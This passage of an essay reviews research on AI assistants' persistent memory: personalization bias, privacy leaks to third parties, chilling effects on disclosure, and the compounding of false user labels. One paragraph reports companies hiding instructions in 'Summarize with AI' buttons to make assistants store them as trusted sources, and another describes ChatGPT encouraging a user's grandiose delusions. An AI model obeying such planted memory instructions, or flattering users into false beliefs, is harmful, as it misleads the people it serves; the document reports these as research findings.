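Fang and colleagues emphasize the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users. Six of the stronger models scored between one and five points lower for disadvantaged users. Five points is less than two of the 33 questions left in the test. The gap is real, since it held up over many profiles, but in several models, having any profile at all lowered scores by more than the gap. Llama 3.2 lost about 20 points whether the user was rich or poor. In contrast, GPT-OSS improved with either kind of profile, and Qwen2.5 did better for disadvantaged users.

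In a further experiment, the researchers varied only the user's gender, age, religion and ethnicity, in 81 combinations. Several models were less accurate when the user was Muslim, non-binary or over 65, but the pattern again depended on the model. DeepSeek-R1 did better with Christian users than with Muslim ones, while Qwen3 4B did much better with Muslim and non-binary users and worse with elderly ones.

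A similar difference appeared when models gave advice, which is closer to what people use assistants for. The researchers rewrote a second test in the first person ("I'm feeling anxious about my upcoming presentation. What should I do?") and scored each model's choice among four reactions against an expert ranking. Claude 3.7 gave significantly worse advice to women and non-binary people than to men, while a version of Qwen3 did the reverse.

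These results show that two people can describe the same problem in the same words and get help of different quality. Neither can tell, because each sees only their own answer. This is a problem even though the results don't show that AI always favors the privileged.

A real assistant that retrieves only relevant notes might never load the user's job when answering a question about Kevin. Selective retrieval works less well for personal advice, where the user's age or job looks relevant. Training may help more. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 pairs of answers to prefer the one that set irrelevant personal details aside. In Gemma-2-2B, a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage, and overall accuracy rose by about ten points. Both models became somewhat worse at following instructions, perhaps because they had learned to disregard part of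 their input.

### True facts, wrong recipient

People increasingly ask assistants to write to others on their behalf, which can reveal a stored memory to someone who was never meant to have it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem, based on Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. It uses ten invented users, each with about 147 stored details on subjects such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. Eight models wrote messages for these users to recipients such as a landlord, a bank's loan officer or an emergency room.

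GPT-5 judged whether each detail was necessary or inappropriate for each message, once as a person who guards their privacy fiercely, once as a pragmatist and once as someone who doesn't much care about privacy. The researchers kept only the cases where all three judgments agreed, so they counted only leaks that even the unconcerned person would object to.

In one leak, a message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned that the user's nursing license had been suspended. In another, a message to an HR department included the case number of a divorce. Emergency room staff learned that the user's employer was withholding a $3,500 bonus, and a loan officer learned how much weight the user had lost.

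The benchmark has two main scores. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that a model includes. The violation score is the share of sensitive details that the model reveals at least once where it shouldn't, across all the tasks and five attempts at each. This second score accumulates. If a detail has a probability *p* of slipping into any one message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it slips out at least once in *n* messages is

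1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each message has a one-in-a-thousand risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak over 200 messages is about 18%. GPT-5's score rose in a similar way, from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and reached 25.1% when the model attempted each task five times. The last figure means that after heavy use, about a quarter of a person's sensitive details had gone to someone who shouldn't have had them, not that a quarter of the messages contained a leak. This cumulative share is the right measure for a record that lasts for years.

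The other models' violation rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, but it also left out more than half of the details that its messages needed. Mireshghallah and colleagues see a basic trade-off between discretion and usefulness, but their results suggest it isn't strict, because GPT-5 included almost as many of the needed details as Qwen (56.6% against 57.6%) with little more than a third of the violations.

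Asking for discretion didn't help much. When the researchers told GPT-5 to include the absolute minimum and put privacy above all else, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. It could usually tell which subject was relevant but had more trouble choosing details within that subject. In letters to a college's financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial details and leaked 14% of those it should have withheld. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced violations with almost no drawback, at least in the one pair of Qwen models the researchers compared.

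The most important experiment for the question of forgetting held the useful memories constant and gradually added irrelevant ones. Violations rose steadily, but completeness did not change. For these tasks, the extra memories only created more chances to leak, and an assistant that had discarded them would have written equally complete messages. But a detail that is useless to a landlord may be essential to a doctor, so it often makes more sense to withhold the detail from the landlord than to delete it.

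CIMemories uses synthetic users and single-message tasks, and it gave the models every memory at once instead of a relevant selection. GPT-5 supplied the labels and was also one of the models tested. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) studies whether reorganizing the same memories reduces their unintended use. It avoided CIMemories for its main experiments because many of the memories don't make sense in isolation and a large part of the released data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. It used Pulipaka and colleagues' PersistBench instead, which tests both leaks between subjects and memory-induced sycophancy. On the other hand, CIMemories missed hints and partial disclosures, because it counted a detail as revealed only if a message stated it explicitly and in full.

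Training assistants to be more helpful may be part of the cause. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that it rewards a model for sharing all the information it has. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used their benchmark to test models after further training for helpfulness, and found them worse at telling necessary disclosures from inappropriate ones. Its example is a visa application that mentions an inheritance dispute.

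A model with memory can apply even a harmless preference where it doesn't belong. A user who likes jokes and emojis in chat probably doesn't want them in a letter to a court. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models hold back a user's preferences when they write to third parties. OpenAI's preference test rewards a model for applying what it remembers, so a good score doesn't show whether the model can also hold back.

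Outsiders can also tamper with an assistant's memory. According to CJR, Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had embedded hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one could make a user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. Such instructions could still affect an assistant without persistent memory, but only until the conversation ended.

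### Do any of the benefits require judgments?

Memory's clearest benefits require storing only facts and preferences. An assistant can help a photographer by remembering their equipment, a vegetarian by remembering their diet, and a patient by keeping an accurate record of their drugs and diagnoses. In OpenAI's travel example, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore around the user's taste for wildlife photography and quiet dinners. It comes closest to judging the user when it calls their requirement for air conditioning "unusually strict." This comparison with other people adds nothing to the plan, since a note that the user needs strong air conditioning would have led to the same hotel.

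The case for remembering judgments of ability is stronger. Alice, the workshop's imaginary pupil, brings a word-problem score to her new program. The score covers one narrow skill, has a date, comes from an assessment, and goes only to a program that teaches mathematics. Her profile also lists the mistakes she makes, such as confusing an inverse with a reciprocal. A tutor would probably find that list more useful than the score, though the score is quicker to use.

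There is much less evidence about judgments of character. None of the experiments described here compared an assistant that stored such judgments with an otherwise identical one that stored only facts and preferences. *Memory makes the difference*, a study of how different types of memory affect an assistant's answers, likewise observes that "far less is known" about this than about memory in general. The closest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, and it isn't encouraging. Understanding a student's personality better didn't make the models more willing to disagree with the student, and understanding a student's politics better made the models' explanations more slanted.

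The usual argument for storing judgments is that people don't announce that they are anxious or impatient, so an assistant has to infer it to treat them well. Nie and colleagues' PersonaVLM rates users' personalities for this reason. In many cases, though, storing an instruction would work as well. "Start with the short answer" helps an impatient user just as much as "User is impatient." An instruction is also easier for the user to check and change, and it gives other systems less information to misuse.

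An instruction won't work if the user would never agree to it. Jain and colleagues mention a man who, over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. A friend who knew that he got carried away by grand ideas would have been slower to encourage him, and an assistant with that in its notes might have been too. This is probably the best case for storing a judgment of character, because the person it would protect is the one least likely to ask for it. It is also risky, because the same note could lead an assistant to dismiss a good idea. A model that was equally skeptical of such claims from every user wouldn't need the note.

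A ban on stored judgments would not prevent all the harms of memory either. In CIMemories, models leaked plain facts, and the profiles in Fang and colleagues' study mostly described people's circumstances, such as their work, family and connections. The models made judgments from those facts while answering. If an assistant has a note that a user is a single mother with two jobs, it can treat her as struggling without a second note that says she is.

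## Do people hold back when they are remembered?

People hold back a little online when something reminds them that companies or governments are collecting their data. But most of the evidence on chatbots suggests that people open up to them, telling them things they would keep from a friend. People may share slightly more when an assistant uses its memory. A few experiments have varied the assistant's memory, but none has cleanly tested whether people say less because they know an assistant will remember what they say.

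A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech, searching or disclosure because someone may record or judge them. The parent who typed "I shouted at my son again" might have asked a vaguer question, or none, if they had expected the assistant to keep the remark. They would then have got worse help with bedtime, and nobody would have noticed, because an unasked question leaves no record.

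### Three explanations

The oldest explanation for why people hold back is calculated fear of punishment. In the 1950s and 60s, the US Supreme Court struck down several overreaching anti-communist laws partly because they discouraged lawful speech, and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer later developed the idea into a theory. On this view, people who can't tell what a vague law forbids avoid some lawful speech too.

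Privacy scholars such as Daniel Solove extended the idea to surveillance. In their account, people fear what may happen to their information, such as a leak, misuse by a stranger or an entry on some official list. They still weigh harms against benefits, but the harm needn't be a legal penalty.

Jonathon Penney, a law professor at York University in Toronto, argues in *Chilling Effects* (2025) that people rarely know the law well enough, or calculate carefully enough, for either account to explain what researchers observe. Under Penney's conformity theory, people who feel watched move toward the norms of their group, often without noticing. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, compares this to passengers lining up at a bus stop although no rule requires it. In an interview, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026), Penney names four things that strengthen the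 effect: observation, uncertainty, a threat aimed at the individual, and the watcher's power.

The explanations differ most about a private chat that no other person reads. Nobody designed these explanations for chatbots, so the last two columns of this table are extrapolations.

| Explanation | Why people hold back | In a private chat | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated fear | They might face punishment | Little effect, except on subjects that could interest the police, a court or an employer | A credible promise that nobody with power over the user can get the chat |
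| Privacy harm | The information might leak, or someone might misuse it | More effect for more sensitive subjects and longer-lasting records | Reliable deletion |
| Conformity | They adjust to what a watcher would approve of | Some effect even if nothing ever leaks, provided the assistant feels like an observer | Feeling less watched and judged, which deletion alone might not achieve |

If Penney is right, persistent memory should make people hold back a good deal, because a synthesized profile is about one particular person, its contents are uncertain, and a very large company holds it. A lasting judgment should also have a stronger effect than a stored preference, since it is more personal. But these predictions depend on users experiencing the assistant as an observer, and many apparently don't. The theory is also hard to test by asking people, because they may conform without knowing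 it.

### Wikipedia and Google after 2013

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed how widely the agency monitored the internet. Penney (2016) found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell significantly after the revelations, using data that covered more than 81 million page views. Marthews and Tucker (2017) found a similar fall in Google searches across 41 countries.

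The Google study included merely embarrassing terms as well as terms that might interest a government, and searches for both fell. Privacy harm and conformity can each explain why people would stop looking up something embarrassing but legal, while fear of prosecution can't easily explain it.

These studies have the great advantage of recording what huge numbers of people did without knowing they were being studied. But everyone heard the news at about the same time, so there was no comparable group who hadn't heard it. Anything else that changed in mid-2013, including what was in the news, could have contributed to the fall. The results also depend on which articles and search terms the researchers counted as sensitive.

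Total traffic also can't show whether people gave up on a subject or looked it up elsewhere. Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, gained traffic from June 2013. Some of the people missing from Google had probably switched to it as a sensible precaution, and they may have learned everything they wanted to know.

Penney says that a later study with the legal scholar Danielle Citron found the same pattern on Google and Wikipedia after the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion in the US. A second case makes it less likely that the first was a coincidence. But in both cases people had reason to fear a government, which is a much more serious threat than an assistant that remembers their bedtime problems.

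*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other studies that found little or no effect. After a German law against online hate speech took effect, a study of over 7 million comments on ten Facebook pages found slightly more deleted comments but no other sign of self-censorship. A survey of 504 people in Hong Kong found that the national security law had no direct effect on political expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by guarding their privacy and became more politically engaged. People who fear such a law may also be careful about what they tell a survey. Teaching Austrian students how companies collect data did not significantly change their behavior.

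### A randomized experiment in Switzerland

Festic and colleagues ran the most careful test so far. They studied dataveillance, the automated, continuous collection, retention and analysis of people's digital traces. Their 827 participants, who were representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, believed the study was about online news.

In the autumn of 2023, participants received 19 prompts on their phone or computer, one every three days for six weeks. Each was a notification with a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. For each person and each prompt, there was a separate 70% chance that the notification and article mentioned dataveillance. For instance, the version of one article without dataveillance reported on new abortion bans in US states, while the version with it reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because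 they feared their data could be used against them.

Participants then rated how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the topic online, from 1 to 5. They also said whether they felt comfortable searching for information about it and, if so, pasted a link to what they found. For some topics, they were also asked a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, and could reply that they weren't comfortable answering online.

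| Outcome | Effect of reading about dataveillance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with sharing an opinion | Down 0.17 on a five-point scale | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Comfort with searching | Odds multiplied by 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Comfort with disclosing | Odds multiplied by 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.93 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If, for illustration, 80% of people were comfortable searching, the odds would be 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.87 gives about 3.5 to 1, or 78%. The ratio for disclosing would lower the same 80% to about 75%. Festic and colleagues call the effects small. The drop in comfort with sharing opinions was about half the 0.36 gap between men and women.

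These results are causal because the experiment compared each person with themselves and assigned the articles at random. Someone who is always cautious is cautious after both kinds of article, so their caution doesn't affect the comparison. Random assignment meant that a bad week or a delicate topic was no more likely to coincide with one kind of article than the other.

The cause of the drop is less clear. The articles raised participants' sense of being watched by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while comfort with sharing opinions fell by more than that. The scale may have been insensitive, since most people already felt watched and their answers barely changed from one prompt to the next. But the two versions of an article also differed in other ways. An article about women deleting their apps describes a danger and also shows other people withdrawing, and readers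 might have followed their example.

Festic and colleagues also asked whether people who had seen more of the dataveillance articles overall were less comfortable. They found a significant association for searching but not for sharing opinions or disclosing. They suggest that people react in the moment without necessarily making lasting changes to their behavior.

That may be true, but these null results are weak evidence for it because exposure varied very little between people. With a 70% chance at each prompt, nearly everyone saw about 13 such articles, typically within two of that number. For opinions, the estimated difference between someone who always saw the dataveillance version and someone who never did was 0.42 points. That is more than double the momentary effect, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true difference could be zero.

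The experiment mostly measured how comfortable participants said they felt, and nobody had to post an opinion. The search question came closer to real behavior because people had to produce a link. Declining to answer a personal question is also real behavior, but here participants were declining to answer a university they said they trusted. In later focus groups with 33 of the participants, all said they adjusted what they do online, and some thought they held back more in everyday life than in the study. The researchers take this as a sign that the true effect is larger. It might be, but these participants had just seen their own results from an experiment on self-censorship, which could easily have influenced what they remembered.

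Some evidence about behavior comes from social media. Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, describes a study in which some participants posted less often and expressed fewer emotions once they knew researchers were monitoring their accounts. Saha worries that the same will happen with chatbots if users stop believing their conversations are private.

### What people tell chatbots

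So far, many users seem to doubt that their chats are private but confide in chatbots anyway. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal questions.

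They may still have been holding back. The 53% who hadn't discussed their health may have been wary, or may have had nothing to ask. Someone can also ask about a rash and leave out the affair that might explain it. But a strong chilling effect is hard to reconcile with these figures.

People often say they confide in software because it won't judge them. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of a health app, participants wrote diary entries about things they wouldn't normally have been comfortable sharing with other people, such as a relative's death. One participant didn't want to bother friends with such things. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people interviewed by a chatbot felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or evaluated. A short review, *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025),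 cites a study in which people were more likely to disclose something shameful to a disembodied voice than to a human interviewer or an agent with a body. The review also notes that findings in this field sometimes conflict.

Most of this research compares a machine with a person, so it can't show whether people would tell a machine even more if it forgot. A user could be more open with ChatGPT than with a sister, but still less open than if ChatGPT kept nothing.

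If people confide in a chatbot because, as they say, it doesn't judge them, an assistant that stores lasting judgments of them would remove that reason to be open. This is a plausible argument for refusing to score users, although it assumes they would know about the scoring.

People may well not notice that they are being remembered. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students work with a copy of ChatGPT's interface. At first the students concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In a second session, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send certain personal details. It let them disguise the details and turn off memory and training. The students then became more careful and sometimes removed information that the panel hadn't flagged. The study was small and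 the personal details came from the researchers' own materials, but it fits the Swiss result that people react when something draws their attention to data collection.

Other users do limit what they say. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost everyone said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them, sometimes about grief and trauma. But a few participants used only text, because they found it too easy to get carried away when speaking and reveal something by accident. People in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* censored themselves in a different way, speaking freely and later deleting particular conversations to shape what their AI companion "knew" about them.

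The use of temporary chats would be a good indicator of holding back, because people choose them to avoid being remembered. There seems to be no public data on how many people use them, or for what. There is also little evidence on regret, and the best of it comes from an experiment on memory.

### Experiments that vary memory itself

In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included an old hurt and a difficult conversation they needed to have. The study randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that started fresh each day, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire everyone filled in beforehand.

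Participants whose chatbot had a memory didn't describe their conversations as more or less intimate than the control group did, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they regretted sharing or how creepy they found the chatbot. But the number of personal statements in their messages, as counted by software, rose faster with memory, by about 0.25 per session against 0.16 in the control group. Most of the extra statements were opinions and personal experiences. The average count over all five days was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The count wasn't one of the study's main planned measures, so the increase is only suggestive.

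If anything, then, people spoke more freely when the chatbot remembered them. But the experiment doesn't really test for a chilling effect, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether the chatbot remembered them and instructed it not to mention its summaries. Participants in the memory group did notice that the replies were more personal, but experiencing an assistant that uses your past is different from knowing that it keeps a record. Everyone had also just given the researchers details of their health, politics and income, so people who dislike being recorded had probably dropped out before the first conversation.

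The memory group's chatbot also had instructions to personalize its replies, which the control group's did not. These instructions seem to have had their own effect, since the memory group was less inclined to follow its chatbot's advice on the first day, before the chatbot had anything to remember. The researchers also told the chatbot to use only what people had stated and not to speculate about them, so the experiment didn't test how people react to inferences or to lasting judgments.

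In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 Americans talked to a chatbot in two short sessions on different days. The chatbot introduced itself either as a "friendly stranger" who wouldn't remember them or as a "friendly companion" who would. One session was about loneliness and lost relationships, and the other was about hobbies, books and food.

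When the loneliness questions came first, people were more comfortable with the stranger (about 5.9 versus 5.2 on a seven-point scale). When the hobbies came first, comfort did not differ significantly, and people enjoyed the second conversation more with the companion. Many human relationships work this way. People may tell their troubles to a stranger on a train, or to a friend they got to know over easier subjects, but not to someone they have just met who says they will remember everything.

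Some participants said they opened up because of the promise to forget. "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info," one wrote. A participant with the companion suspected that it was "just harvesting some info." The promise also led some people to expect intimate questions, and one was rather disappointed not to be asked about anything secret.

Cox and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of whether memory has a chilling effect, and they found one, but only for sensitive questions from a new acquaintance. Their study can't isolate the effect of memory, because the two chatbots also differed in their persona, the benefits they advertised and whether the old conversation stayed on the screen. The stranger chatbot promised not to judge, which could have made people comfortable even if it had remembered them. The study also measured how people felt about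 disclosing rather than what they disclosed. People wrote slightly more to the stranger, 84 words against 71, but the difference wasn't significant.

Studies in which people know from experience that a chatbot remembers them have mixed results. The privacy concerns in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* arose when the chatbot quoted people's earlier words exactly. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) describes findings that the long-term memory of CareCall, a chatbot that checks on people by telephone, encouraged disclosure but also raised concerns about privacy and chronic illness. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and Eguchi, 2026) followed 24 people through ten sessions with an agent that remembered them. Those who already felt closer to the agent rated its memory more highly, so a simple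 correlation between memory and openness could reflect influence in either direction.

### How memory can draw people out

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) suggest a way that memory could increase disclosure even if nobody feels more trusting. They had one language model play 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes from US census data, and talk to an assistant over 80 sessions. The assistant could consult its memory in half the runs.

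Memory made no difference to what the simulated users revealed in the first session or in their opening message in later sessions. Once the assistant had replied in a later session, however, users revealed the exact value of an attribute in 18.5% of turns with memory, against 12.1% without. The assistant would mention or assume something from an earlier session, and the user would confirm it, often adding a detail. For example, if a user once mentioned changing shifts, the assistant can plan around shift work the next time, and the user will probably agree and say which shift.

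Holding back didn't protect these users very well. Correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and refusing to discuss a subject is also a clue. Simulated users without health insurance declined to talk about insurance more often than those who had it, and after a refusal, the model's next guess shifted toward "not covered" by 33 percentage points. If being remembered makes people avoid a subject, a system that interprets silence this way could use their avoidance to infer what they are withholding.

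Simulated users can't feel watched, so this experiment couldn't have found a chilling effect if there was one. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight real people, alternating between memory and no memory. They asked the participants not to state any of the attributes, but the model inferred more new attributes about every participant while memory was on. Eight people is a very small sample, but the result agrees with the DeepMind study. When an assistant simply starts using its memory, users revealing too much currently looks like a bigger risk than users saying too little.

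### What a better experiment would have to measure

A good experiment would separate what an assistant remembers from what its users believe it remembers. That requires at least four groups, with memory on or off and users told about it or not. Telling people something false would raise ethical problems, so the untold groups would have to agree in advance to learn the details later. The assistant's tone and instructions should be the same in every group. The experiment should last for months, because people may get used to being remembered, or may become wary only after an assistant brings up something they had forgotten saying.

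The hardest thing to measure is what people leave out. Counting disclosures isn't enough, since a person with few problems has little to disclose. Researchers would need to know in advance what each participant could have mentioned, perhaps from a confidential questionnaire held by a separate team, and then check how much of it the participant told the assistant. The DuckDuckGo result shows why they should also record when people open a temporary chat, delete something, switch to another service or ask a friend instead.

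Holding back can also be prudent, as when someone leaves a passport number out of a request for travel tips. But leaving out a drug they take when asking about side effects could be dangerous. An experiment should therefore have experts judge whether the missing information would have improved the answer.

Varying the safeguards would help decide between the three explanations. If people open up once they know that no authority can obtain their chats, they were probably afraid of punishment. If reliable deletion has the same effect, privacy harm is the better explanation. If they stay guarded despite both promises but relax when the assistant stops commenting on what they are like, that would be good evidence for Penney's theory. Another group could use an assistant that remembers the same facts but also rates its users. Comparing this group with one whose assistant remembers without rating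 would show whether refusing to score makes people more candid, which none of these experiments has tested.

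## What happens when people are scored, and when their records are erased?

People who expect a score change what they show the scorer, so the score partly measures their guess about what will raise it. Erasing bad records has helped some of the people lawmakers wanted to help, but in credit and hiring much of the harm fell on similar people with clean records. All of this evidence comes from settings other than AI assistants, and some of it doesn't apply to them.

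Scoring people can add an incentive that recording them doesn't. In the Swiss experiment on dataveillance, people read about data collection, but nobody scored them. If a shop goes beyond keeping its customers' receipts, and uses them to rank customers and answer the phone faster for the best ones, people have a reason to look like good customers.

### Performing for the assessor

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. Some participants imagined applying for a job or a college place, but most were applying to join a real pool of research participants. Those who believed an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human assessor.

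One of the studies also had a group that faced no assessment. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well statements such as "I would figure things out logically" described them. The average was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. Both kinds of assessor made people describe themselves as more analytical, and the AI had more than twice the effect of the human.

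These shifts are small, but they could change who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would pass with an AI assessor and fail with a human one. The researchers chose this cut-off themselves, though they found similar patterns with others. The group without an assessor wasn't applying for anything, so part of the difference may come from wanting the job rather than from being scored.

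Those ratings are self-descriptions, but in the studies with the research pool, people had to choose what to put first. In one, 1,789 participants tried to win a place in the pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. People who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking put the analytical attributes slightly higher.

They were apparently adapting to what they believed about machines. In another study, the researchers asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Those participants then ranked the analytical attributes lower than people with a human assessor did. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision weakened the original effect but didn't remove it.

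If an assistant rated its users' self-control, and the parent from the earlier examples knew it, "I shouted at my son again" might become "I was a bit short with my son." The assistant would then give advice for a milder problem, and the stored rating would be wrong too. This differs from a chilling effect because the parent still asks the question, so counting how much people disclose could miss it.

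But the applicants wanted something from their assessor. A user with a bedtime question gains nothing by seeming calm unless the rating changes how the assistant treats them. I expect users to put on little of an act if a score only adjusts the tone of replies, and a lot if it determines whether their account stays open.

### What rankings do to the ranked

A designer could prevent this performance by hiding the score, but research on rankings suggests that this would solve only part of the problem. In *Rating the Rankings*, Espeland and Sauder (2009) describe how American universities react to the annual lists in *U.S. News & World Report*. Most educators criticize the lists' methods and resent their influence, but they can't ignore a change in rank because applicants, alumni and employers act on it. Schools' reactions range from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fear for jobs.

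An earlier paper by the same two sociologists, summarized in ScienceGuide's *Hoe werken internationale rankings nu echt?*, traces these reactions to two mechanisms. Commensuration puts different qualities on one scale, so that a law school with excellent teaching and one with famous researchers become number 31 and number 38. A self-fulfilling prophecy occurs when a ranking helps make itself true. If a school drops a few places, some strong applicants go elsewhere, and the next year it is a slightly weaker school. According to Higher Ed Dive, a trade news site, the harms that the sociologists' later book attributes to rankings include gaming, reduced diversity and apathy about ethics.

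A score can become a self-fulfilling prophecy even if the person scored never learns of it, whereas people can only game a score they know about. Suppose an assistant has stored "struggles with complex ideas" about a user. The assistant gives simpler explanations, the user asks simpler follow-up questions, and the memory system counts those questions as further evidence. A law school can see its rank and dispute the method, but a user who doesn't know about the note can't dispute it.

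### How false labels accumulate

Even a fairly accurate system will mislabel most of its innocent users if it runs for long enough and never removes a label. Suppose an assistant checks every conversation for manipulation, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly labeling an innocent user "manipulative." If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label after *n* conversations is

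1 − 0.99ⁿ

Small risks of a leak add up by the same arithmetic in CIMemories. If labels expire after ten conversations, only the last ten can matter, so *n* never exceeds 10.

| Conversations so far | Innocent users with a permanent label | Innocent users with a label that expires after 10 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.6% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 9.6% |

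Expiry helps a great deal, but most of the remaining labels can still be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users really are manipulative, and the check catches them in half of their conversations. After 100 conversations, all 100 have permanent labels, but so do about 6,280 innocent users. With expiry, about 950 innocent users are labelled, so nine labels in ten are still false.

Requiring two flags within ten conversations works much better. It would label about 42 innocent people and 99 of the manipulative ones.

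All of this depends on errors being independent, and real errors probably aren't. A crime novelist, or someone writing in a second language, may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. Suppose the 1% average comes from a tenth of users who each face a 10% risk per conversation, while everyone else faces none. Permanent labels then reach only 10% of innocent users, which looks better than 63%. But expiry does little for that tenth, because about 65% of them carry a label at any given time. Requiring two flags also protects them less, since the second flag often repeats the first mistake.

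One label can also lead to another. The assistant reads its own notes, so an ambiguous joke looks worse when the user is already marked as manipulative. If a current label raises the risk of another false one from 1% to 10%, and each new label restarts the expiry period, the share of innocent users with a label rises from 9.6% to about 16%.

An appeal process lowers the error rate if people use it. If appeals immediately removed four out of five false labels, the effective risk of a false label would be 0.2% per conversation. After 100 conversations, about 18% of innocent users would have a false label if labels were permanent, or 2% if they expired. But users can't appeal against a label they can't see, and many who can see theirs won't bother.

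### Expunged convictions

Few people may apply to have their records erased, even when they are eligible. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2019) found that in Michigan, just 6.5% of people legally eligible for expungement, which removes a conviction from the public record, obtained it within five years. If only 6.5% of falsely labeled users got their labels removed, the 63% in the example would fall to about 59%. Clicking "delete" is far easier than going to court, so more users should get their labels removed, but the Michigan figure is a good reason to make labels expire by default.

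Within a year, the people who did obtain expungement had wages over 22% higher than expected from their earlier trajectory, mostly because unemployed people found jobs and people with very little work found steadier or better-paid work. Their rates of later crime were also very low and compared favorably with the general population's.

These people chose to apply, however, and some may have done so because they were about to look for work, in which case their wages might have risen anyway. *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying records that were hidden without a request. A federal law stops background-check companies from reporting most charges that are more than seven years old and didn't lead to a conviction. Maryland applies the same limit to convictions when the job is lower-paid, and Pennsylvania began sealing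 non-convictions automatically under a 2018 law. The paper links court records to tax data and finds no improvement in employment, on average, under any of the three policies.

An earlier study by the same team, *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion. Employment rose among people who had probably asked for a reduction in their felony conviction, but not among those who received one without asking. Telling some of the second group about their reduction made no difference, so not knowing about it probably doesn't explain the lack of benefit. Michigan's 22% therefore seems to reflect who applied more than what erasure does.

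Agan and colleagues suspect that the damage happens early, when someone loses a job because of their record. The resulting gap in employment then counts against them at the next interview, and clearing the record doesn't remove the gap. In Pennsylvania, clearing a record 18 months after the charge already seemed to be too late. It did increase participation in gig work, such as driving for a ride-sharing app, although from a very low base. Gig platforms check criminal records but often don't look at employment histories.

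If that explanation is right, it favors short expiry over deletion on request years later. Removing "poor self-control" from a profile after two years doesn't make up for the worse answers the user got in the meantime. An assistant could still resemble the gig platform, because it starts each reply from whatever notes it has, and a deleted note has no further effect. But anything the system had derived from the note would keep affecting replies, as an employment gap still affects an applicant after a record is erased.

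### Chile deletes its defaults

In February 2012, Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting the existing defaults of about 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. The law covered people whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, roughly $5,000. Supporters presented it as relief for people who had fallen into debt because of the 2010 earthquake. The deletion happened only once, and the bureaus kept reporting new defaults.

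Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, measured what happened to everyone else. They couldn't see the banks' risk models, so they trained an algorithm to predict defaults on bank loans, once with the deleted records and once without. Without those records, the predicted risk fell for 95% of the people with a default. It rose for 89% of the people with none, by an average of 29% across that group, because the algorithm could no longer distinguish them from defaulters.

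The researchers then compared both kinds of borrower with people whose predicted risk had barely changed.

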